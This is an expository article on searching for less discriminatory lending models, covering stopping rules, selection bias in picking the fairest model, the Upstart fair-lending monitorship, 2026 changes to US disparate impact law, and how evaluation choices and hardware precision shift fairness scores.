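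The expected reduction in disparity from training one more model is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. Both usually shrink as the search goes on. The latest of t models has a one-in-t chance of being the best. Suppose ten retrainings produce approval gaps of 11.2, 12.4, 10.1, 11.7, 9.6, 10.8, 12.0, 10.3, 9.9 and 11.1 points. Only the third and fifth models improve on the best so far, by 1.1 and 0.5 points.

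That is only an average. A company may have been unlucky so far, in which case the next model is more likely to be an improvement. Hays and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound. After t models (t ≥ 2), the probability that the next one is better is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where α is the accepted risk that the bound fails at any point in the search. Because the bound covers the whole search, the company can check its results after every model and stop whenever it likes. The improvement cannot be larger than the current gap, if the company does not count gaps in the other direction. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the expected reduction, and the company stops when this falls below c/b.

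The table below uses α = 0.05 and assumes gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of 10.9 points and a standard deviation of 1.3. Hays and colleagues report these values for the Adult data and gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Models trained | Smallest gap, on average | Expected reduction from one more model | Bound on the chance of improvement | Bound on the expected reduction |
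|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4 points | 0.14 points | 67% | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 8.5 | 0.03 | 27% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 0.005 | 7.4% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.0004 | 1.0% | 0.07 |

The first 20 models reduce the gap by 2.4 points on average, and the next 980 reduce it by only another 1.8. If each model costs $100 to train and the company values a one-point reduction at $1,000, it should stop when the expected reduction from one more model falls below 0.1 points. That happens after about seven models, but the company would have to train about 650 before the upper bound on the expected reduction fell below 0.1. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every possible distribution of gaps, including one in which any better model has no gap at all. A company that can assume fairer models become steadily rarer may halve the bound.

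The certificate applies only to the pipeline that produced the models. A fairer model could still exist, and using other features or optimising directly for less disparity might help. A pipeline that returns nearly the same model every time would pass easily, however large the disparity. The proof also assumes that the models are independent draws from one fixed procedure, so a developer who adjusts the settings after seeing each result cannot use it. Every model must also be good enough to deploy, which the company can ensure by discarding inaccurate ones.

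Hays and colleagues tested their rule on Adult, employment records from Alabama and New York mortgage applications, comparing white people with everyone else. For each dataset and type of model, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. Selection gaps often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one brought a gain of only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The rule generally stopped tens of models later than it could have, and later still for logistic regression and the mortgage data.

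The 20-point spread is probably larger than what a lender could gain, because it pools models from 45 different samples and a lender has only one dataset. Hays and colleagues add that lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, which would probably make retrained models more alike. Their models cost about $0.00004 each to train, so the cost of a lender's search would also be very different.

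### Why the fairest run looks fairer than it is

The table above uses true gaps, but a developer can only measure gaps on a limited number of people. The model with the smallest measured gap has usually been helped by chance. In the earlier example with 200 minority and 800 majority members, measurement noise gave the gap in error rates a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between models. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the "fairest" model would show a gap of about 5.5 points, even though its true gap is still 10.

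If the models' true gaps differ, part of the apparent improvement is real. That share equals the variance of the true gaps divided by the variance of the measured gaps. With a standard deviation of 1 point for the true gaps and 1.8 points for the noise, it is 1/(1 + 1.8²), or 24%. The next table shows the average result of choosing the best of 100 models whose true gaps average 10 points.

| Standard deviation of true gaps | Standard deviation of noise | Measured gap of the chosen model | Its true gap |
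|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.8 points | 5.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the second row, the search appears to reduce the gap by 5.2 points but reduces it by only 1.2. Measuring the gap on four times as many people, as in the third row, halves the noise, so the apparent reduction is smaller but a larger share of it is real.

Testing on a fresh set of people, whom the developer used neither to train the models nor to choose between them, corrects the exaggeration. The luck that got one model chosen does not carry over to new people, so the chosen model in the second row would on average show its true gap of 8.8 points. A single measurement could still be several points off if the new set is no larger than the old one. The correction also works only once, because if the developer dislikes the result, trains more models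 and tests them on the same people, those people become part of the selection.

This problem also affects the stopping rule. To apply it to measured gaps, Hays and colleagues assume that the exaggeration does not shrink, on average, as the search continues. If so, the true reduction from another model cannot be larger than the measured one. They describe the assumption correctly in words, but the inequality in their formula is reversed.

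They ran 225,000 simulated searches for each dataset and method. When they applied the rule to true gaps, the bound failed fewer than ten times in total. With measured gaps, it should have failed in at most 5% of searches. For ordinary models, it never failed on the mortgage data but failed in 16 to 38% of searches on the employment data. When they trained the models with a fairness constraint, it failed in up to 48%. They attribute the excess failures to their simulation, which draws from a fixed pool of models, and expect the assumption to hold in practice. However, their check of the assumption reverses the inequality, so it does not support that expectation.

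### Gains that disappear on new data

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested whether the gains from retraining carry over to new people. They divided each dataset into three parts, for training, choosing a model and final testing. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, drew 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest selection gap on the second part, and measured its gap on the third. They repeated the draw 2,000 times, each time comparing the chosen model's gap with the average for the 100 drawn. Some searches varied the sample of training data, and one varied only the random seed.

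| Data and model | What varied | Change in gap on test data | How often the chosen model was the fairest on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | sample | −4.5 points | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | sample | −1.7 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | seed | −0.6 | 30% |
| Adult, random forest | sample | −1.0 | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | sample | −0.2 | 1.1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | sample | −1.4 | 1.8% |
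| German Credit, random forest | seed | +0.2 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | sample | −0.6 | 1.3% |

All four reductions on Adult were statistically significant, and none of the changes on German Credit were. The searches on German Credit did hardly better than picking one of the 100 models at random, which would find the fairest model 1% of the time. That dataset is small, and its gap was already tiny, which left little room to reduce it. Each repetition drew a new set of models but kept the same split of people between choosing and testing, so the significance tests do not account for chance in how people were split.

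The searches on Adult also changed utility, which Laufer and colleagues define as the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate. Utility rose by about 1.2 points for the random forests but fell by 1.9 for logistic regression, so some reductions in disparity came with lower utility. In most of the random forest searches, the developer passed over a model that was fairer on the test data. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing companies for having considered and rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory.

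### What counts as a fairer model, and when one exists

Measured results alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm. Laufer and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. Suppose a court measures accuracy on a lender's original data and the gap between groups on people who applied later. If no two applicants are identical, a rule could approve exactly those people in the original data who repaid, and approve every later applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap on the second, but no lender could use it. Some ordinary models, such as large neural networks, can memorise their training data in a similar way, so no clear boundary separates this rule from a real model.

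Laufer and colleagues therefore require that an alternative can be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. This projection depends on the evidence available at the time. Suppose two models look the same during development and the company picks one at random. If data on later applicants show that the other has a smaller gap, the company should perhaps switch, but it could not have known about the smaller gap earlier.

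They also calculate when reducing a gap must lower a company's utility. Take 800 applicants from a majority group, of whom 60% would repay, and 200 from a minority group, of whom 40% would. A perfect model approves only those who would repay, which leaves a gap of 20 points in approval rates. Approving 40 more minority applicants closes the gap with the smallest loss of utility. They make up 9.1% of the 440 people who would not repay, so utility falls from 1 to 0.909 if false positives have a weight of 1. For any model with a utility of 0.909 or less, there is therefore an alternative with no gap and at least the same utility. This limit is unlikely to constrain a real lender, because a model that approves 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones has a utility of only 0.6. But the calculation assumes knowledge of who will repay, and training may never produce the alternative.

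Finding the best alternative can also be hard. Laufer and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete even when the company knows the whole population, so no fast method is known for all cases. The problem is hard because people with identical features must get the same decision. Each decision then shifts the gap by a different amount, and finding the best combination is like finding numbers in a long list that add up to an exact total. Dai and colleagues avoid this by deciding about each person separately, so every reversal within a group narrows the gap by the same amount. Even in Laufer and colleagues' setting, an efficient method can come very close to the best solution. A company could therefore rarely blame computational difficulty for missing a large improvement.

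### Searching without the company's resources

Someone who challenges a company's model often has little data or computing power and no access to the model itself. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whether a fairer model exists without training a model as large as the company's. The lowest loss that any model of a given size can reach at each selection gap forms a frontier. If the company's model lies far from this frontier, another model could have the same loss and a much smaller gap.

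Their main result is an upper limit on the frontier, which has the form

loss = B(N, D) + h(gap),

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training examples. The function h depends only on the population. A larger model or dataset therefore lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. Earlier research on large models suggests how B falls, often in proportion to 1/√N and 1/√D. In that case, a model with 100 times as many weights has a tenth of the loss that comes from limited size.

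The challenger trains small models with different penalties on the gap, fits the curve to the results, and then enters the sizes of the company's model and dataset into the formula. The company has to provide those two sizes and small samples of its training and test data. Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough, since the formula has seven unknown constants, but they recommend using more. With only seven, there would be no results left to check the fit.

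Tests of the method have so far used only simulated data, with 10,000 examples and 20 features. They used 100 penalties for each model size and three training runs per penalty. The curves matched the results well but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. Sets that agree for small models may lead to different predictions for a much larger one. The experiments varied the size of the model but not the amount of data.

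Cen and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative, because the small models may not reach the true frontier and the formula gives an upper limit on the loss. A fairer model would be at least as easy to find as the estimate implies. But they suggest that a challenger could place the fitted curve below all the observed results. This would make the company's model look further from the frontier and could lead the challenger to claim a fairer alternative that does not exist.

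## The legal duty to look for a less discriminatory model

A lender may be breaking US civil rights law if it could have used an equally accurate model with a smaller approval gap. Any such violation would depend on disparate impact, the doctrine that a seemingly neutral practice can be illegal because it burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient reason. A separate doctrine, disparate treatment, covers intentional discrimination and the open use of a trait such as race. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case. In 2026 federal agencies stopped applying disparate impact to lending under the main credit statute, although Congress has not changed that statute.

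### Two equally accurate models in court

Suppose a lender uses model A, which approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Model B predicts default equally well and approves 49% and 45%. A disparate impact case against the lender has three steps:

1. Harm. The plaintiff shows that model A disadvantages a protected group. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For model A it is 40/50, or 0.80.
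2. Business necessity. The lender shows that model A serves a legitimate need, for example by predicting who will default.
3. Less discriminatory alternative. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with less disparity. Model B, with a ratio of 45/49, or 0.92, would be such an alternative.

The third step is hard for a rejected applicant, who has neither the lender's data nor its training pipeline and may never learn that model B is possible. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose changing the second step instead. They reason that model A is not "necessary" if the lender could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory model with reasonable effort. The lender would therefore have to show that it had searched reasonably before using model A. The plaintiff could still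 propose an alternative that the search had missed.

The proposed duty to search has some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative with less racial impact existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the plaintiff's task, and in 1991 Congress wrote a version of that framework into employment law. Black and colleagues argue that the 1975 decision gave plaintiffs an additional route without relieving employers of the earlier burden. They note that federal guidelines from 1978 still expected employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. In housing, however, a 2013 federal rule put the burden on the plaintiff. In the full version of their article, Black and colleagues call the duty to search novel because no court had yet addressed the question.

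Suppose the lender had built model B during development and rejected it. Under the proposal, the lender would have to explain why business necessity required model A. Laufer and colleagues warn that this could be unfair if model B's advantage became clear only later. But without a duty to search, a lender can avoid creating evidence of a less discriminatory model by never comparing its models for disparity. That strategy would no longer work if failing to search counted against the lender.

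### Cost, accuracy and the use of race

Searching for a less discriminatory model costs money. Under the proposal, a lender would need procedures for obtaining or estimating applicants' demographic traits, measuring disparities before and after deployment, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues reply that developers already train and compare many versions of a model, so also comparing their disparities adds little cost. They say collecting new data costs more, but improved accuracy may recover the expense. They would expect companies to follow practices that research has shown to work, and to spend more when the disparity is larger.

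That still leaves "reasonable" vague. Hays and colleagues' stopping rule could make it more precise, but only after someone decides how much weight to give each point of disparity.

A second objection is that a less discriminatory model might be less accurate. Black and colleagues define an alternative as equally accurate within a tolerance, so adopting one should not meaningfully reduce performance. They consider this requirement stricter than existing law. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment agency has suggested "comparably effective". In cases against the finance companies of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, named alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. A lender could define performance so narrowly that no other model qualifies,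 so Black and colleagues would make the lender justify its definition as well as its model.

In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, and some lawyers might read the decision as forbidding a lender to prefer model B because of its racial impact. Black and colleagues give two reasons against this reading. The case rested on the Equal Protection Clause, which does not apply directly to private companies. It also concerned the use of race in decisions about individuals, whereas a developer who compares models uses race only to calculate group totals, and the chosen model then applies the same rule to every applicant.

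They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. By their reasoning, the safest method from the previous section would be to retrain a model without using race and compare the results, and the riskiest would be to set a lower cut-off for one group, as the fairest solution of Dai and colleagues effectively does. The distinction is less clear when a developer searches thousands of models, because a large enough search can produce nearly the same result as directly optimising for a small gap.

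### The search at Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform that uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model uses unusual data, including applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that education data could disadvantage communities of colour. That December, the groups and Upstart appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The CFPB had also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

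In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor applied the three steps to a real lending model. It looked for alternatives if a group's approval ratio was below 0.90 and the disparity was statistically significant. Only the results for Black applicants met both conditions. The monitor assumed that the model served a legitimate business need and went on to the third step.

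The search used an optimisation method to try many subsets of the model's existing variables, and also adjusted the training settings. Black and colleagues write that the monitor tried every possible subset, but Relman Colfax describes only a large number. The monitor would not recommend a model that created significant new disparities for another group or made existing ones worse. It also ruled out models that became noticeably less accurate for one group.

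Upstart measures error with a score that combines predictions of default and early repayment. Because the score is confidential, the monitor published only differences in points. It focused on two of the alternatives it had found.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
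| Investors' annual rate of return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |

Models 2 and 4 both improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 improved them more and would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor considered its error too high to recommend it. Model 2 gave Black applicants the largest improvement among the models whose error the monitor found acceptable.

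The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which puts any model with different predictions at a disadvantage. In a separate check, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 was the closest to the true number. Under the same assumption, Upstart would have earned more with either alternative, because it receives a fee for each loan. The projected losses would have fallen on its lending partners and investors, who could have taken their money elsewhere.

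The monitor used a bootstrap and found that the improvements in approval ratios were statistically significant. Its sample of 100,000 applicants was large enough to keep most sampling noise small. But a bootstrap over applicants doesn't measure how results vary with the training seed, so some of the improvement could be due to the seed used in one training run rather than the new set of variables.

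### How much accuracy a lender has to give up

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about what counts as equal performance, which is set by the tolerance ε in the formal definition of the set of good models. Existing law gives no number for ε. Under the official commentary on the CFPB's lending rules, the test was whether a less disparate practice could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well".

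Upstart tests its models by cross-validation. It divides its loan data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. Suppose there are five parts, and the existing model's error scores on them are 470, 490, 500, 510 and 530. An alternative model's error score is five points higher on each part.

The existing model averages 500 across the five parts, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so the standard error of its average is 22.4/√5, or 10 points. The alternative's average of 505 is within one standard error of the existing model's average (490 to 510), so the monitor would presume that the alternative meets the lender's needs equally well. The monitor reasons that the lender accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed the existing model.

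Upstart compares the models on each part of the data. In the example, the alternative is five points worse on every part, so the difference is clearly real, and Upstart would reject the alternative. The numbers in Upstart's real case were similar. The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the existing model, and Model 2's error was 4.8 points higher.

Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference because variation that affects both models equally cancels out, as in the paired comparison of BERT models. The monitor's range also depends on how many tests the lender runs. With 15 parts instead of five, Relman Colfax puts the range at about 5 points, but considers this too narrow because the results are not independent. If they were, 25 tests would narrow the range to about 4.5 points and exclude Model 2, even though neither model had changed.

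But a real difference can be too small to matter to the business. With enough data, Upstart's method could detect a trivial loss in performance and reject a fairer model because of it. The monitor tested whether small differences persist after deployment. It trained a simplified version of the existing model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's position, but the evidence covers only one later period. The monitor had also used data up to 2021 to choose the variables, so the later loans were not an independent test.

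Model 2 identified borrowers who would default about as well as the existing model did, so much of its extra error may have come from predicting early repayment. Errors of that kind matter to investors, but the similar performance on defaults weakens the concern that Model 2 would lead to loans for people who could not repay them.

Relman Colfax suggests a more direct way to judge whether a loss matters, which is to check whether the company ignores losses of the same size elsewhere. Some lenders, for example, keep using a model until its performance falls by a set percentage. This test favours Upstart, which typically replaces a model when the new one is at least one point better and so has reason to regard a loss of 4.8 points as important. A tolerance based on business decisions like these would be easier to defend than one that depends on the number of tests.

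The dispute also weakens the claim that a lender can usually reduce disparity without losing any accuracy. Black and colleagues cite the monitorship as evidence that equally accurate, less discriminatory models exist in practice, but Model 2 counts as equally accurate only if one accepts the monitor's tolerance. The monitor, Relman Colfax, says in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), that less discriminatory alternatives often perform worse on the lender's chosen measure because developers optimised the existing model for that measure.

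### How the monitorship ended

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later models. By March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and improved testing before every update. But it rejected the monitor's tolerance for lost accuracy, and the monitorship ended in an impasse.

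Relman Colfax warned that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, and that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". In the joint announcement by Upstart (2024) and the two advocacy groups, an Upstart executive said the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart had developed a new search method but, citing its operational costs, planned to use it mainly when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80. At a ratio of 0.85, Upstart would normally search only with more traditional methods.

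Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, a kind that federal law allows for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered lower rates to some applicants based on where they lived, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it. Because the monitorship was voluntary, no court decided whose tolerance was legally correct. Both sides asked regulators for clearer guidance on when a lender must adopt a less discriminatory model.

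### Federal law since July 2026

Two years later, the CFPB removed disparate impact altogether from Regulation B, the lending rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the rules had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

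The CFPB issued its final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on April 22, 2026. The rule removes the effects test and states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. It also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to the CFPB's official notice, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change.

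The CFPB had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce fair lending law, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It now looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August.

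An agency can change its rules and enforcement, but only Congress can amend a statute. The position therefore differs from one law to another.

| Law | What it covers | Disparate impact in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | The statute does not mention it; Regulation B now rejects it; the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission do not enforce it |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | The Supreme Court accepted it in 2015; the change to Regulation B does not alter that decision |
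| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 |
| State law | Varies by state | Some states continue to enforce it |

For car loans, student loans and most personal loans, the main federal question is therefore whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, which the Supreme Court has never decided. Private plaintiffs can still argue that it does, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But plaintiffs may struggle to win damages, because the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

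A lawsuit could answer that question. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their challenge to the removal of disparate impact, the new limits on special purpose credit programmes, and the narrower ban on discouraging applicants. American Banker had predicted in *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* that litigation over the rule could take years, and this suit was only about five weeks old in early December.

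### What states still enforce

The attorneys general of 14 states set out the opposite position in September 2026, in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They write that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws Congress has passed or change protections under state law. The guidance creates no new obligations, but in it the states tell lenders that they intend to keep enforcing the existing ones. According to American Banker, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules of their own.

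Massachusetts had already applied its law to automated lending. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, after alleging that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The case shows that a lender can face a state penalty over its testing even when federal agencies have lost interest. Like the Upstart monitorship, it concerned education data and ended without a court decision, so it does not establish how thoroughly a lender has to search.

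### The arguments over disparate impact

Supporters argue that a rule against only intentional discrimination would miss much of the harm. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other signatories say that disparate impact removes barriers that exclude people unnecessarily and can "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination". In Rouzer's announcement, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center says that credit discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in financial products that use AI. A model trained to predict default has no intentions, so a regulator who looks only for direct evidence of intent will seldom find any in the model.

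The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, the agency notes that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate impact claims under every antidiscrimination law. The Court accepted them in housing partly because the Fair Housing Act refers to the effects of an action, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. The agency also expects the change to reduce the burden on lenders. It estimates that the rule affects about 12,000 banks and other deposit-taking institutions and 482,000 other lenders, according to HousingWire. The 2025 executive order adds the argument that the threat of liability is unfair because it pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results by group, when they should treat people as individuals.

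The existence of equally accurate models is relevant to some of these arguments. If a lender can replace a model with a less discriminatory one that is equally accurate, the original model's additional disparity serves no business purpose, and comparing a few models is a modest burden. This reasoning is less persuasive when the fairer model is slightly less accurate, as at Upstart. It doesn't affect the CFPB's argument from the statute, which depends on what Congress meant in the 1970s.

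The executive order's concern is harder to dismiss, because a lender that has to keep every group's ratio above 0.90 could retrain its model until one version passes, and choose that version because of its racial results. That version may have passed by luck, so a regulator would have to test it on new applicants and require the lender to disclose how many versions it had tried.

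## One model, many fairness scores

A fairness score depends on the evaluation as well as the model. A regulator who tests a lender's finished model has to decide which applicants to include, how to group them and which difference between the groups to measure. Different choices can produce different scores even though the model's predictions stay the same.

Suppose a model approves or rejects each of 950 applicants. It approves 400 of the 800 in group A, 30 of the 100 in group B and 35 of the 50 in group C. Twenty of group B's records are incomplete, all for applicants the model rejected.

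| Evaluation | Approval rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups | A 50%, B 30%, C 70% | 40 points |
| Group C left out because it is small | A 50%, B 30% | 20 points |
| B and C merged | A 50%, B and C 43.3% | 6.7 points |
| B and C merged, incomplete records left out | A 50%, B and C 50% | 0 points |

All four gaps are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Merging groups B and C shows whether people outside group A do worse on average, so group C's high approval rate hides group B's low one. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a model looks acceptable on every attribute in a report but harms a subgroup within them.

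Leaving out incomplete records has a large effect here because the model rejected everyone in them. The effect can be much smaller, as in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), which evaluates software that helps health insurers decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Leaving out records with unknown demographic details did not change the paper's conclusions about sex, age or socioeconomic status, but it made the estimates for race less precise.

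### 61,440 models and 28 evaluations

A multiverse analysis lists the decisions an analyst could have made differently, repeats the analysis for every combination, and reports all the results. Psychologists introduced the method after many published findings failed to replicate. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied it to fairness, using US census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. Their fairness score is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1.

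They varied nine design decisions, including which features to use, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to divide ages and incomes into bands, which of four model types to train, how to split the data into training and test sets, and where to set the cut-off. The combinations produced 61,440 models.

They also varied three evaluation decisions. An evaluator could compare racial groups separately or merge all minorities into one group, keep or exclude the small groups, and use the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model.

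Under one fixed evaluation, the models' fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The method of splitting the data explained 37.5% of the variation, its interaction with the cut-off explained 31.3%, and the cut-off alone explained 8.1%. Every other decision or combination explained less than 1%. But the models also differed in accuracy, which ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%. Even a model that scores 0 may be useless, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gaps.

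The second result is that the same model's fairness score can vary widely depending on how it is evaluated. For 94.5% of models, the lowest and highest scores across the 28 evaluations were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another. This flexibility can benefit whoever chooses the evaluation.

### Tiny groups and extreme scores

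Very small groups probably account for much of this range. When the evaluator keeps racial groups separate, the score is the largest difference between any two of nine categories. The smallest category makes up about 0.01% of the data, or three people in a test set of 30,000. If only one of them has public insurance, a single prediction determines whether the group's true positive rate is 0% or 100%.

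This could also explain why the method of splitting the data mattered so much. Each method puts different people in the test set, including different members of the smallest groups. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other seeds and found the same decisions important. Chance could still be the cause, because the methods would again have selected different people in every repetition.

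*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of disparity are too high on average when some groups are small. Suppose a model has a true approval rate of 50% for each of six groups, and the test set contains 25 people from each. The measured rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the highest and lowest will differ by about 25 points on average, even though the true rates are equal. Dropping small groups reduces this error but leaves their members out of the evaluation. An evaluator could instead keep them and report a margin of error for each group.

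### The same model on different hardware

Even after an evaluator has fixed the model, the people and the gap to calculate, the computer that runs the model can affect the result, because rounding affects the model's predictions. Rounding errors made during training can grow as training continues and lead to a different model, as in the experiments with identical seeds, but errors made when running a finished model do not grow in this way.

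Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, use the term "numerical execution contract" for everything that determines this arithmetic, such as how many digits the computer keeps and in what order it adds numbers. A decision can change only if the rounding error is at least as large as the distance between the score and the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a person's exact score is 0.50002, a rounding error of −0.00005 lowers the score to 0.49997 and reverses the decision. The same error would not change the decision for someone with a score of 0.7.

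Several ordinary settings affect the size of the error. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. TF32, a faster mode on Nvidia's graphics processors, rounds the numbers it multiplies to about three, and the 8-bit format FP8 keeps even fewer. Software also usually processes people's data in batches. One FP8 set-up on an AMD chip applied a single scaling factor to the whole batch, so a person's score could depend on who else was in it.

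Zhang and Chu kept the models, records, cut-offs and audit code fixed and changed how the computer ran the models. The four tasks were to predict income, employment, mortgage approval and readmission to hospital within 30 days. They tested three simpler types of model and two language models, which answered a question about each person's record. The table compares the results for the smaller language model, which has 4 billion weights, with those from a run at higher precision.

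| Setting | Decisions changed, of 204,204 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit, on each of three chips | 0 | 0% |
| TF32, Nvidia H100 | 41 | 0.02% |
| 16-bit (BF16), Nvidia H100 | 586 | 0.3% |
| 8-bit (FP8), Nvidia H100 | 3,654 | 1.8% |

The people affected varied by chip. TF32 changed 41 decisions on the H100 and 39 on another Nvidia processor, but only 22 decisions changed on both. FP8 had its largest effect on the hospital readmission task, where it changed 4.1% of decisions, although the model was hardly better than chance there.

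Retraining a small neural network changed more of its decisions than any of these settings did. When Zhang and Chu retrained the network with a new seed, 3.4% to 8.0% of its decisions changed, depending on the task. Changing only the arithmetic affected at most 31 of its decisions, or 0.04%, in any task.

### Whether the group results changed

Zhang and Chu then checked whether these changes altered the conclusions about groups. Their tests included a 5-point limit on gaps and the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a group's selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate indicates adverse impact. Changing only the arithmetic altered none of the 312 conclusions in the planned tests. When they weighted the records to represent California's population, one gap rose from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on another. These increases were far too small to matter, but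 they turned a pass into a fail.

The 8-bit and 16-bit set-ups changed some conclusions, but none based on the four-fifths rule. Many of these set-ups also rounded the model's weights or used different software, so Zhang and Chu do not attribute the effects to arithmetic alone.

The clearest example is the larger language model, with 24 billion weights, which predicted whether people had a job. Under strict 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between men and women was 5.7 points in selection rates and 5.2 points in true or false positive rates, whichever gap was larger. With FP8, these gaps fell to 4.2 and 3.9 points, so the model passed two tests it had failed under 32-bit arithmetic.

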